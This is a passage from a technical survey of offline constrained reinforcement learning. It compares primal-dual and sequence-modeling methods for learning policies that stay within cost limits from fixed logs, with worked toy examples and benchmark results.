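\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_a d(s',a) = \frac{\rho(s')}{T} + \sum_{s,a} P(s'\mid s,a)\,d(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s',\\
& T\sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,d(s,a) \le \kappa .
\end{aligned}
$$

The equation for each $s'$ is a flow condition, which means that a policy can be in a state only as often as it starts there or arrives there. Every $d$ that satisfies all of these equations comes from a policy that chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $d(s,a)/\sum_{a'} d(s,a')$.

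An offline learner doesn't know $P$ and can estimate it only where the log has data. To stay near the data, it can require $d(s,a) \le C\,d^{\mathcal{D}}(s,a)$ for every state-action pair, which allows exactly the policies whose concentrability coefficient is at most $C$. A larger log allows a larger $C$. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (Chen, Zhang and Wen, 2022) presents an algorithm called DPDL that uses a cap of this kind and also bounds the sum of the ratios $d(s,a)/d^{\mathcal{D}}(s,a)$.

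Keeping the cap and minimizing cost instead of maximizing reward gives the lowest supported cost:

$$\kappa_{\min}(C) = \min_{d \ge 0}\; T\sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,d(s,a) \quad \text{subject to the flow condition and } d \le C\,d^{\mathcal{D}} .$$

If $\kappa < \kappa_{\min}(C)$, every policy inside the cap exceeds the limit, so no method confined to the cap can meet the limit. This follows from the definitions and is not a reported finding. A safe policy may still exist outside the cap, but the log holds less evidence about it than the developer decided to require.

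Because both distributions sum to 1, the cap at $C = 1$ allows only the log's own distribution, so $\kappa_{\min}(1)$ is the average cost of the log. Raising $C$ loosens the cap, so it can't increase $\kappa_{\min}$. Because $C$ appears on the right-hand side of a linear program, $\kappa_{\min}$ is convex in $C$, so each further increase of the same size reduces the minimum cost by the same amount as the previous one or less.

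Chen and colleagues proved that the highest reward a safe policy can earn within their cap rises as the cap grows, until the cap admits an optimal policy, and then stays flat. They use this result to choose the cap when the right value is unknown. Their procedure starts with a small cap, solves the problem, and checks that the solution is safe and approximately satisfies the flow condition. It then doubles the cap and repeats these steps until the reward stops improving. With high probability, the final cap is at most four times the smallest one that admits an optimal policy.

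A limit of exactly $\kappa_{\min}(C)$ is still too strict to guarantee. Chen and colleagues proved that if the constraint leaves no slack, every algorithm has an expected violation of at least order $\sqrt{SC/n}$ on some problems, ignoring factors of episode length. Theorists therefore assume Slater's condition, which requires some policy to have a cost at least $\varphi$ below the limit. A learner confined to the cap has a slack of $\kappa - \kappa_{\min}(C)$.

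Adding a few constraints has little effect on the number of records needed in the worst case. Without constraints, that number grows in proportion to $SC$ for $S$ states. For $A$ actions and $I \ge 8$ constraints, Chen and colleagues proved a lower bound that grows in proportion to $\min(SA, S+I)\,C$. The linear program has $S$ flow equations and $I$ constraints, so it has an optimal solution with at most $S+I$ nonzero entries. Each constraint can therefore force at most one more state-action pair into the policy. DPDL nearly matches the lower bound when the slack $\varphi$ is fixed, but the number of records it needs grows as $1/\varphi^2$ as the slack shrinks.

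### Prices and intermediate policies

Many methods replace the limit with a price $\lambda \ge 0$ on cost, called a Lagrange multiplier:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - \kappa\bigr).$$

The learner looks for a saddle point, where no other policy gives a higher $L$ at the current price and no other price gives a lower $L$ for the current policy. Such methods are called primal-dual, after the optimization terms for the policy and the price. A typical one works as follows:

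1. Estimate the current policy's expected reward and cost from the log.
2. Raise the price if the estimated cost is above $\kappa$, and lower it otherwise.
3. Adjust the policy to do better on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost.
4. Repeat for many rounds and return a random mixture of the policies from all of them. The mixture draws one policy at the start of each episode and follows it to the end.

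In the toy example of cautious and reckless drivers, the expected costs are 2 and 30 and the limit is 5. Suppose reckless driving saves 14 minutes per trip. The reckless policy scores higher when the penalty is below half a minute per unit of cost, and the cautious one scores higher when it is above. The penalty therefore stays near half a minute while the policy switches between the two. A mixture that drives recklessly on 3 trips in 28 has an average cost of exactly 5.

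The learner finds this mixture only if its cost estimates are right. If the log contains little reckless driving and the learner estimates its cost at 10 instead of 30, the learner will drive recklessly on 3 trips in 8. Its estimated average cost will be 5, but the true average will be 12.5.

Hong, Li and Tewari (2023), in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain why updating the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on the safety constraint, needs so much data. Their algorithm, PDCA, adjusts its policy by comparing it with an optimal one, and cautious estimates are enough for that. The multiplier update depends on whether the current policy's cost is above or below $\kappa$, so it needs an accurate estimate of that cost for every policy the learner tries. If a cautious estimate is much too high, it raises the multiplier even when the policy is within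 the limit, and the learner becomes needlessly careful.

Hong and colleagues assume that the log covers every candidate policy, because nobody knows in advance which policies will come up during learning. They measure coverage by the average ratio along a policy's path instead of the maximum. The assumption is awkward for a safety problem because the candidates usually include dangerous policies. Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) object in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this assumption would require data from every dangerous state and action.

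Wei and colleagues also conjecture that primal-dual methods need this assumption. They cite an earlier result that coverage of a single policy is not enough to learn two-player games offline, and the search for a saddle point resembles such a game. The conjecture is too broad, because DPDL is a primal-dual method that needs some slack inside the cap and coverage of only an optimal policy. The difficulty arises in methods that evaluate each intermediate policy from the log.

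### Methods that need less coverage

Wei and colleagues avoid the price update by fixing the penalty in advance. Their algorithm, WSAC, penalizes a policy only when it appears more costly than a chosen reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The log must cover the reference policy, and the result satisfies

$$J_c(\hat\pi) \le J_c(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \text{estimation and optimization error} + O(1/\lambda).$$

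This guarantee keeps the learned policy within the cost limit only if the reference policy is within it. If the developer has no reference policy, Wei and colleagues suggest training one to imitate the logged behavior. In the toy example, that imitation policy has an average cost of 10.4, so WSAC could return a policy with twice the permitted cost and still satisfy the guarantee. The method suits a developer who already has a trusted controller and wants to improve on it.

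Other methods keep an adjustable multiplier on the cost constraint but apply it to the linear program. They write the candidate as $d = w\,d^{\mathcal{D}}$ and search for the weights $w(s,a)$ instead of calculating them from a given policy. They estimate the candidate's cost by averaging the logged costs with these weights. With the weights held below $C$, every intermediate candidate is a reweighting of logged records. During the search, a candidate may violate the flow condition and so match no real policy. A second set of multipliers, one for each flow equation, penalizes these violations to push the search toward a valid occupancy measure.

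DPDL does this for problems small enough to list every state in a table. *Safe and Efficient* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to large problems with an algorithm called POCC. POCC allows small violations of both the flow condition and the cost limit, and these allowances shrink as data accumulate. It requires an extra set of functions rich enough to detect any violation of the flow condition. It also needs the behavior policy's probability of choosing each action in each state to turn the learned ratios back into a policy. Zhang and colleagues estimated these probabilities by counting, which works in a small grid world but not for camera images.

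A different approach treats the policy as one of the unknowns to solve for. *Offline Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for Linear MDPs* (2023) introduced it for problems that have no cost limits and whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features. The number of records it needed grew as $1/\varepsilon^4$ for an error of $\varepsilon$, so halving the error took 16 times as much data. Hong and Tewari (2024), in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs*, reduced the growth to $1/\varepsilon^2$ and extended the approach to problems with cost limits.

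Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, removed the linear structure. Their algorithm, PDOCRL, starts from the observation that the occupancy measure has two jobs in the linear program: it determines the estimated reward and cost, and it determines the policy. They give the second job to a separate policy variable and link the two with a multiplier $Q(s,a)$. For episodes of $T$ steps that start in state $s_1$, the quantity that PDOCRL estimates from the log becomes

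$$\hat L = \frac{Q(s_1,\pi)}{T} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\Bigl[r_j - \lambda c_j + Q(s'_j,\pi) - Q(s_j,a_j)\Bigr] + \frac{\lambda\kappa}{T},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight on record $j$ and $Q(s,\pi)$ is the average of $Q$ over the actions that $\pi$ would take in $s$. PDOCRL searches for the weights and policy that make $\hat L$ large against the $Q$ and $\lambda$ that make it small. It never needs the log's probabilities or a reference policy.

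| Method | Log must cover | Function classes must contain | Also needs | Bound on expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPDL (Chen and colleagues) | an optimal policy | nothing (uses tables) | slack inside the cap | $\kappa$ |
| PDCA (Hong and colleagues) | every candidate policy | every candidate's value functions; an optimal policy's ratio | slack | $\kappa$ plus an error |
| WSAC (Wei and colleagues) | the reference policy | every candidate's value functions; the reference policy's ratio | a reference policy | reference policy's cost plus an error |
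| POCC (Zhang and colleagues) | an optimal policy | an optimal policy's ratio; functions that detect flow violations | the behavior policy's action probabilities | $\kappa$ plus an error |
| PDOCRL (Ko and colleagues) | an optimal policy | every candidate's value functions; an optimal policy's ratio | slack; a bound on $C$ | $\kappa$ plus an error |

The table shows only the main requirements. The papers also disagree about which algorithms are computationally efficient. Wei and colleagues call WSAC efficient because it has no inner loop to tune the penalty for violating the safety constraint. Ko and colleagues consider both WSAC and PDCA inefficient because each round requires finding a value function that minimizes a maximum over a set of weights, and no general method does that quickly.

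PDOCRL's advantages require more data as well as stronger assumptions. Its error bound grows in proportion to $C$, whereas DPDL's grows as $\sqrt{C}$. If $C$ is ten times larger, PDOCRL needs a hundred times as many records to guarantee the same error, and DPDL needs ten times as many.

### Spurious saddle points and faulty extraction

PDOCRL's functions must include every candidate's value functions, which is a strong requirement. Ko and colleagues show what can go wrong without it, using an example in which rewards halve in value with each step of delay. The left road leads to a reward of 1 per step forever. The right road leads to a fork, where one branch gives 2 per step forever and the other gives nothing. Going left is worth 1, and so is going right and then taking the good branch, because the larger reward arrives a step later.

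Suppose the only available weights describe the left road, and the only available $Q$ functions are multiples of the optimal value function. Consider a policy that goes right and takes the worthless branch. The optimal value function gives the right road a value of 1, which is the value of choosing well at the fork. The policy chooses badly there, but the weights cover only the left road, so the mistake does not affect $\hat L$. The result is a spurious saddle point, where the equations balance even though the policy earns nothing.

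Adding the bad policy's own value function removes the problem. A policy's true value function makes the bracket in $\hat L$ average to zero at every state-action pair, so with unlimited data, $\hat L$ depends only on the policy's real reward and cost, whatever the weights are. The minimizing side can choose this function to reveal that a policy is bad. PDOCRL therefore doesn't need data about every intermediate policy, but it needs a function class that can represent all their values. A developer cannot confirm from the log that a neural network meets this condition.

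Ko and colleagues found a separate problem in methods that learn ratios first and extract a policy afterward. COptiDICE, a common practical method, does this by behavior cloning in which each logged action counts in proportion to its learned ratio. Their Proposition 1 gives a small case where such cloning fails. Two situations are equally common. In the neutral situation neither action matters, and in the critical one the right action earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. The log contains all four combinations in equal proportions, and there are only two candidate policies:

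| | First action in the neutral situation | Right action in the critical situation |
|---|---|---|
| Good policy | 1/8 of the time | always |
| Bad policy | 7/8 of the time | 1/7 of the time |

The learned ratios are correct in the critical situation. In the neutral situation they put almost all the weight on the first action, which does no harm by itself. Someone who knew the log's probabilities could convert these ratios into an optimal policy. But weighted cloning has to choose the candidate that fits best overall, and the bad policy fits the neutral situation much better. Weighted cloning would choose the good policy by a tiny margin if it had infinite data, but with $n$ records it chooses the bad one whenever the log happens to contain more neutral records with the first action than critical records with the right one.

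The probability of this is at least 1/4 for every log size and approaches 1/2 as the log grows. The ratios in the example change slightly with $n$, so the good policy's margin shrinks too fast for extra data to help. If the wrong action in the critical situation were harmful, the bad policy would cause harm in six out of seven critical situations and the good policy in none. The failure depends on the learner having to choose from a short list of candidates. If it could choose any action in each situation, cloning would pick the right action in the critical one, since no other action there has any weight.

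Experiments by Ko and colleagues suggest that extraction also causes problems in less contrived tasks. On eight simulated control tasks, a variant that extracted its policy afterward had an average cost of 1.96 times the limit, compared with 0.30 times for PDOCRL. PDOCRL's low cost may partly reflect inactivity, because it earned almost no reward on several tasks.

### What "near-feasible" guarantees

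PDCA, POCC and PDOCRL have what theorists call near-feasible guarantees. With high probability over the randomness in the log, the policy's expected cost is at most $\kappa$ plus an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the policy may exceed the limit at any finite log size. Papers often state this error per step, which makes it look smaller than it is. An error of 0.01 per step adds up to 1 over 100 steps, so a policy with a limit of 5 could have an expected cost of 6.

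A developer usually cannot calculate the error either, because the published bounds omit constants and depend on the coefficient of an unknown optimal policy. DPDL's doubling procedure can handle an unknown coefficient, but it still requires a known amount of slack.

The guarantees for PDCA and PDOCRL apply to the random mixture of policies from all rounds, not to the last policy alone, which a developer might prefer to deploy because it is simpler. They limit only the average cost, so single trips can still exceed $\kappa$.

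If there is enough slack, aiming for a stricter limit can remove the excess in expected cost. Hong and colleagues proved that running PDCA with a limit slightly below $\kappa$ gives a policy that satisfies $\kappa$ itself with high probability, and the number of records needed stays of the same order. DPDL also tightens the limit. Chen and colleagues show that tightening it by $m$ reduces reward by an amount of order $m/\varphi$, so the same margin loses more reward when there is less slack.

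Hong and colleagues call the slack assumption mild, because a developer who knows that some policy meets the limit can create slack by loosening the limit a little. But the resulting guarantee is then for the looser limit. When the target is zero violations, no policy can have a cost below the limit and the learner can't aim for a stricter one, because costs are never negative.

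## The range of constraint levels in the log

A learner has slack only if some well-covered policy has a cost below the limit, and this depends on how strict the behavior policies were. The constraint levels in a log therefore determine which cost limits a learner can learn to meet from it. Each level's share of the data determines how much evidence the log contains about that level.

### A log with two of three routes

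Suppose a delivery robot chooses one route per run, and its log contains only two of the three possible routes:

| Route | Share of logged runs | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 90% | 10 | 5 |
| Slow | 10% | 4 | 0 |
| Middle | never tried | 7 | 2 |

The developer sets a limit of $\kappa = 2$ on expected cost. A policy that takes the fast route with probability $p$ and the slow route otherwise has an expected cost of $5p$ and an expected reward of $4 + 6p$. The limit allows $p$ up to 0.4, so the best policy the log supports earns 6.4. The middle route would earn 7 at the same cost, but the learner has no evidence about it.

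The best supported policy takes the slow route on 60% of runs, compared with 10% in the log, so its concentrability coefficient is 0.6/0.1 = 6. The same calculation for other limits gives:

| Limit on expected cost | Fast route | Slow route | Reward | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 40% | 60% | 6.4 | 6 |
| 2.5 | 50% | 50% | 7 | 5 |
| 4.5 | 90% | 10% | 9.4 | 1 |

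At a limit of 4.5, the best policy is the log's own mixture. Lowering the limit by one unit from there adds 2 to the coefficient. If the developer caps the coefficient at 5, the policy can take the slow route on at most half of its runs, so the lowest supported cost is 2.5. The policy then cannot meet the limit of 2, even though a tenth of the logged runs had no cost.

If the slow route makes up only 1% of the log, the coefficient for $\kappa = 0$ rises from 10 to 100, and the lowest supported cost under a cap of 5 rises from 2.5 to 4.75. The logged costs still range from $C_{\min} = 0$ to $C_{\max} = 5$, so the range alone doesn't show that the evidence for strict limits has become ten times scarcer.

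Randomizing between routes helps only because the limit applies to the average cost. If every run must have a cost of 2 or less, any policy that sometimes takes the fast route breaks the limit on those runs, so the learner must always take the slow route and earns 4. The missing middle route therefore reduces the reward by 3 under a limit on every run, but by only 0.6 under a limit on the average.

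### Frontiers of a dataset

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the trade-off between reward and cost in a log with three functions. For a set of trajectories $\mathcal{T}$, they are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{PF}(\kappa) &= \max\{R(\tau) : \tau\in\mathcal{T},\; C(\tau)\le\kappa\},\\
\mathrm{IPF}(\kappa) &= \max\{R(\tau) : \tau\in\mathcal{T},\; C(\tau)\ge\kappa\},\\
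\mathrm{RF}(\kappa) &= \max\{R(\tau) : \tau\in\mathcal{T},\; C(\tau)=\kappa\}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The Pareto frontier (PF) is the highest reward among trajectories whose cost is at or below the limit, and the inverse Pareto frontier (IPF) is the highest reward among those whose cost is at or above it. The reward frontier (RF) is the highest reward at one exact cost, so it is defined only for costs that appear in the log.

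A dataset is $\epsilon$-reducible at $\kappa$ if $\mathrm{PF}(\kappa) = \mathrm{IPF}(\kappa) + \epsilon$. When $\epsilon$ is positive, the most rewarding trajectories are within the limit, so a learner that only maximizes reward may end up safe. A negative $\epsilon$ means that the best rewards come from trajectories that break the limit, as in the three-route log, where $\mathrm{PF}(2) = 4$ and $\mathrm{IPF}(2) = 10$, so $\epsilon = -6$. Liu and colleagues conjecture that a smaller $\epsilon$ makes the optimal policy harder to find. They only compare datasets for the same task, since rewards in different tasks aren't comparable.

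They tested the conjecture on two simulated tasks, in which a four-legged robot or a drone earns reward for moving fast and incurs a cost for speeding or leaving a corridor. From each full log they made a reduced one by removing trajectories that exceeded the limit and earned more than trajectories at the limit. This made $\epsilon$ positive. They then trained three standard offline methods that ignore cost. The table gives the resulting costs as multiples of the limit, with $\epsilon$ as a fraction of the highest reward in the dataset:

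| | Ant-Run, full | Ant-Run, reduced | Drone-Run, full | Drone-Run, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon$ | −0.040 | 0.189 | −0.281 | 0.102 |
| Decision Transformer | 2.47 | 0.91 | 4.69 | 1.03 |
| BCQ | 5.39 | 1.19 | 3.01 | 0.51 |
| BEAR | 1.69 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.00 |

Costs fell in all six comparisons, and the number of policies within the limit rose from one to four. The experiment supports the practical claim that reward-only methods can be safe when the best logged trajectories are safe. It is weaker evidence for $\epsilon$ as a measure of difficulty, because removing high-cost trajectories also lowers the average cost of the log, which would probably have made even a plain clone safer.

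The frontiers also do not depend on how common each kind of trajectory is. Reducing the slow route from 10% of the log to 1% leaves all three functions unchanged, even though the coefficient for $\kappa = 0$ rises tenfold. The frontiers are defined only over single trajectories, so $\mathrm{PF}(2)$ is 4, even though a random mixture of routes earns 6.4 when the limit applies to expected cost.

Luck can distort the frontiers further. Suppose the fast route costs 5 on 99% of runs and nothing on the other 1%. Its average cost is still 4.95, but one lucky run in the log raises $\mathrm{PF}(2)$ from 4 to 10 and $\epsilon$ from −6 to 0. A lucky starting position can have the same effect. Liu and colleagues therefore warn that $\epsilon$ can mislead when the data are noisy or the environment is highly random.

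### Asking a policy for a total cost

Many constrained methods fix the limit $\kappa$ before training, so a new limit requires a new policy. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a crop-spraying drone that should cover as much of a field as the available battery power allows. Its developer would like one policy that takes the limit as an input.

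The Constrained Decision Transformer, which Liu and colleagues introduced, does this by treating control as sequence prediction:

1. Label every logged step with the total reward and total cost from that step to the end of its trajectory.
2. Train a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the logged action from these labels and the recent states and actions.
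3. At deployment, enter the desired total reward and cost as the first labels. After each action, subtract the reward and cost it produced.

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe what such a model learns with unlimited data and a perfect fit. If $\pi_\beta$ is the log's overall behavior and $F$ is the requested pair of reward and cost, then

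$$\pi_F(a\mid s) = \pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{\Pr(F\mid s,a)}{\Pr(F\mid s)} .$$

The model imitates the trajectories in the log that ended with the requested outcome. In the three-route example, requesting a reward of 10 and a cost of 5 produces the fast route, and requesting a reward of 4 and a cost of 0 produces the slow one. A mixed policy averages a reward of 6.4 and a cost of 2, but no single trajectory has those values. If that outcome is requested, the formula becomes 0/0, and the network's response depends on how it generalizes.

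No logged trajectory achieves both a reward of 10 and a cost of 2. Liu and colleagues deal with requests for such unachievable pairs by adding artificial examples to the log. They choose an unachievable pair, find the most rewarding trajectory within the pair's cost limit, and relabel a copy of that trajectory with the pair. Here, the copy would show the slow route. A model that learned from it would respond to the request by giving up reward to stay within the cost limit.

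The model met the limit on all five tasks with this relabeling and exceeded it on all five without it. But relabeling also makes lucky trajectories dangerous, since a single one could become the example to imitate for many requests. To test this risk, between 0.1% and 2% of the high-cost trajectories in the Drone-Run log were falsely relabeled as low-cost. The model stayed within the limit at every noise level when requests were paired with a sample of trajectories near the frontier instead of only the best one. An alternative that deleted rare combinations of reward and cost failed at the 2% level, with a cost of 1.32 times the limit, and also deleted some genuine trajectories.

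Bai and colleagues proved a bound on the gap between the request and the result. Let $\alpha$ be the smallest share of trajectories with the requested outcome from any starting state, and let $\eta$ be the largest probability that a step departs from otherwise deterministic behavior. For episodes of $T$ steps, the gap is at most of order

$$\eta\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)T^2 .$$

For the slow route, $1/\alpha = 10$, which is also its concentrability coefficient. If the slow route's share falls to 1%, the bound grows by a factor of 102/12, or 8.5. The theorem also requires requests to remain consistent as the model subtracts rewards and costs along the way. As stated, the theorem's cost bound limits only how far the actual cost can fall below the requested cost, but a safety guarantee must limit how far the actual cost can rise above it.

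RCDT extends the Constrained Decision Transformer by giving more weight to trajectories with high reward and low cost, learning to estimate future reward, and penalizing estimated future cost. These changes push the policy toward better behavior than it would reach by only matching the requested reward and cost, but they rely on value estimates learned from the same log.

*SaFormer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds a safety check instead. At each step, the model generates 128 candidate actions, predicts the future cost of each, and discards those whose predicted cost exceeds the remaining budget. It then takes the candidate with the highest target reward from those left. Across 27 combinations of log and limit, the policy exceeded the limit 22 times without this check and 5 times with it.

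### Filtering actions by their lowest future cost

CAPS, the method of Chemingui and colleagues, switches between trained policies instead of conditioning on a particular outcome. Its basic version trains one policy to maximize reward and another to minimize cost. At each step, CAPS gets an action from each policy and keeps those for which the cost so far plus the lowest estimated future cost is at most $\kappa$. It takes the more rewarding of these, or the lowest-cost available action if neither qualifies.

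If the cost estimates are perfect and the environment is deterministic, the total cost is at most $\kappa$ or the lowest achievable cost, whichever is larger. In a random environment, the same action can lead to states with different lowest achievable future costs, and the bound grows at each step by the largest such difference. A difference of 0.1 adds 10 to the bound over 100 steps, which could be as large as the limit $\kappa$.

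*Beyond Hard Constraints* handles randomness by adjusting the remaining budget. Let $Q^*_c(s,a)$ be the lowest expected future cost after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $V^*_c(s)$ be the lowest expected future cost from $s$. The method, BCRL, allows an action only if $Q^*_c(s,a)$ is within the current budget $\delta$. Ignoring discounting, the budget after moving to state $s'$ is

$$\delta' = V^*_c(s') + \delta - Q^*_c(s,a).$$

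For example, suppose the budget is 5 and an action has no immediate cost but leads with equal probability to one of two states, whose lowest possible future costs are 0 and 6. These average 3, which leaves a slack of 2. Adding the slack to each state's lowest cost gives next budgets of 2 and 8, which average 5. The policy can therefore continue from the worse state and still meet the limit on average, although some episodes will exceed it.

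BCRL trains one policy for many budgets by attaching random budgets, each at least as high as the estimated $Q^*_c(s,a)$, to every logged transition. The paper describes this policy as able to "generalize to any budget", but the paper's guarantee assumes that the budget is at least the lowest achievable expected cost. In offline use, the estimate of that cost comes from the log. The added budgets let the learner use each transition under many budgets, but they add no evidence about lower-cost behavior.

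In the three-route example with $\kappa = 2$, CAPS and BCRL both reject the fast route because its cost of 5 exceeds the limit, so they earn a reward of 4. This is the best result the log supports if the limit applies to every run, but it is too cautious if the limit applies to the average. A developer could recover the reward of 6.4 by randomly setting the limit before each run, to 5 with a probability of 40% and to 0 otherwise, which would make the average cost exactly 2.

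These two methods have an advantage when the log contains safe parts but no safe trajectories. In the earlier example of two drivers, every logged trip has a cost of 1, but a trip with one driver's gentle merge and then the other's safe following would have zero cost. A correct estimate of the lowest future cost accounts for this combination, whereas a model that imitates trajectories with the requested total cost has no zero-cost trip to imitate. The lowest supported cost can therefore be below $C_{\min}$, even though the total costs of all logged trajectories lie between $C_{\min}$ and $C_{\max}$.

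### Tests inside the logged range

Claims that these methods work for "unseen" limits can mean two different things. The limit may be a value that the developer didn't choose in advance, even though the log contains trajectories with similar costs. Or it may lie outside all the logged costs. Most of the published tests concern the first kind:

| Method | Limits tested | Relation to the logged costs |
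|---|---|---|
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 10, then a range of others | 10 is inside; the others are inside and above |
| SaFormer | 10th, 20th, 30th and 50th percentiles of logged cost; also five stricter limits | the percentiles are inside; the stricter limits are below |
| CAPS | 10, 20 and 40, or 20, 40 and 80; also pairs from 5/10 to 40/80 | chosen by task group, not from each log's range |
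| RCDT | 10, 20 and 40, or 20, 40 and 80 | chosen by task group, not from each log's range |
| BCRL | three per task | main results are averages over the three |

Liu and colleagues built their logs to contain many constraint levels. They trained a policy by trial and error while gradually raising its cost limit from 5 to 80 (10 to 80 on one task), and recorded its trajectories throughout. They then grouped the trajectories by reward and cost and kept a fixed number from each group, so that common outcomes wouldn't dominate the log. At a limit of 10, the Constrained Decision Transformer's cost averaged 0.72 times the limit. Its reward was 83 on a scale where 0 and 100 are the lowest and highest rewards in the log. A policy trained to imitate only the trajectories within the limit also met the limit on every task, with a reward of 71.

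Imitating only trajectories with costs near the limit was less reliable. The cloned policy stayed within the limit on three tasks but exceeded it on two, and its cost on Drone-Run was 3.57 times the limit.

The SaFormer experiments are more informative about how a limit's position within the range matters, because Zhang and colleagues set the limits separately for each log. They used nine logs of simulated running and hopping robots and defined cost as the total torque on the joints. The policy met 26 of the 36 limits. It met all nine at the median logged cost, but missed three at the 30th percentile, two at the 20th and five at the 10th. All 36 limits were inside the logged range, so being inside the range did not guarantee that the policy would meet a limit.

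The results also varied between robots. On the HalfCheetah logs, SaFormer met 11 of 12 limits, but in one of these logs the strictest and loosest limits differed by less than 1%. On one Walker2d log, roughly halving the limit from 3,839 to 1,877 reduced the actual cost by only 10%, from 3,384 to 3,039. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the small number of trajectories in some logs may explain the misses. Early falls may be another reason on Walker2d and Hopper, where an episode ends if the robot falls. A short episode uses little torque, so some of the lowest-cost trajectories may show early falls rather than efficient movement.

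CAPS, RCDT and BCRL use DSRL, a public benchmark of logs from simulated robots and cars. Most of its standard cost limits probably fall within the range of costs in the logs. In the comparison by Bai and colleagues, every task has a policy cloned only from trajectories within the limit, so each log contains some. A policy cloned from the whole log exceeds the limit on 27 of 34 tasks, which suggests that those logs also contain trajectories above it. BCRL's average cost was within the limit on all 38 tasks in its test, and RCDT's was within it on 29 of 34.

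These averages can hide failures at the strictest limit. Suppose a policy incurs a cost of 17 whatever its input. Divided by limits of 10, 20 and 40, that cost is 1.70, 0.85 and 0.43, which average to 0.99. The benchmark would count the policy as safe, even though it exceeds the strictest limit by 70%.

Chemingui and colleagues also report results for separate limits. The lower number in each pair below applies to 17 of the tasks and the higher one to the other 21:

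| Limits | Tasks within the limit, CAPS | Tasks within the limit, Constrained Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 / 10 | 18 of 38 | 11 of 38 |
| 10 / 20 | 28 of 38 | 16 of 38 |
| 20 / 40 | 33 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| 40 / 80 | 33 of 38 | 25 of 38 |

Both methods accept any limit as an input, but they satisfy strict limits much less often than loose ones. Some decline would be expected even with perfect coverage, because the same error in estimated cost is a larger fraction of a smaller limit. The results therefore don't isolate missing data as the cause.

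The range of constraint levels in a log can also have a gap in the middle. Zhang and colleagues criticize earlier experiments that built logs from one safe policy and one unsafe policy. They argue that the costs in such logs fall into two widely separated groups, which behavior cloning can easily distinguish, and that a learner can acquire only the safe policy's fixed constraint. They also object that a developer would already need a safe policy to produce the log used to learn one.

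The three-route log has this structure, and it shows that the second criticism is too broad. When the limit applies to expected cost, a mixture of the two routes can meet every limit between 0 and 5. The criticism is right when the limit applies to every episode, because a policy can then learn only the behavior at each end from the log. The criticism also correctly identifies a weakness in tests of adaptation, since a policy can separate two obvious groups without responding to the limits between them.

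Bai and colleagues ran a related test by keeping only the trajectories with the highest and lowest rewards. When they kept the top and bottom 10%, RCDT's average cost rose on all five tasks but stayed below the limit. On one task, it rose from 0.46 to 0.94 times the limit. Reward stayed about the same on three tasks and fell on two. RCDT still performed fairly well despite the gap in rewards, and the gap may not have caused the higher costs, because the test also removed 80% of the trajectories.

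### Tests outside the logged range

A policy that stays below $C_{\max}$, the highest logged cost, also meets any looser limit, so satisfying such a limit requires no new evidence. The policy may miss additional reward, since the log contains no evidence about what more risk could achieve.

Liu and colleagues tested such limits and found that the Constrained Decision Transformer's cost leveled off while its reward held up. When a simpler behavior-cloning model took the limit as an input, its cost rose sharply on one task and its reward fell on others. The transformer therefore stayed stable on unfamiliar inputs, but the test doesn't show that it can become stricter than the behavior in its log.

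SaFormer tests that harder case directly. Zhang and colleagues removed the trajectories with costs below 3,928 from a HalfCheetah log and then requested five limits between 3,700 and 3,900. After offline training, the policy exceeded all five. Its cost fell as the limit tightened, but only from 4,164 at a limit of 3,900 to 4,046 at a limit of 3,700.

They let the policy collect 200 new trajectories, about as many as the original log contained. During this online fine-tuning, they repeatedly lowered the requested limit to encourage more cautious behavior. They labeled each new trajectory with the cost it actually incurred and added it to the training data. Afterward the policy met all five limits, with costs from 3,656 to 3,837. The robot could run at a lower cost than the remaining log showed, but SaFormer needed new experience to learn how. If cost represented injuries instead of torque,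 collecting that experience could cause the harm the limit is meant to prevent.

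## Proportions of safe and unsafe behavior, and combining their parts

Removing the strictest behavior from a log takes evidence away. Changing how much of the log each behavior makes up leaves some evidence about all of them, but it can still decide whether a learned policy is safe. In the delivery robot example, the fast route has a reward of 10 and a cost of 5, and the slow route has a reward of 4 and a cost of 0. For a limit of 2, the best policy takes the slow route on 60% of runs and earns 6.4. The table keeps both routes in the log and varies only their shares:

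| Slow route's share of the log | Clone's reward | Clone's cost | Best policy's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.4 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 6.4 | 2 | 1 |
| 90% | 4.6 | 0.5 | 4 |

With enough records, a learner that uses the logged rewards and costs can find the best policy from any of these logs. A clone finds it only when the slow route's share is 60%.

### Conservative and tempting logs

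Yao and colleagues call a policy tempting if its expected reward is higher than that of the best policy within the cost limit, which means it must exceed the limit. They call a policy conservative if its expected reward and expected cost are both lower than that best policy's. A log has the same label as the policy that produced it, and a mixed log can be given the label of its clone, which has the same average reward and cost. In the table, the logs with 10% and 50% slow runs are tempting, and the log with 90% is conservative.

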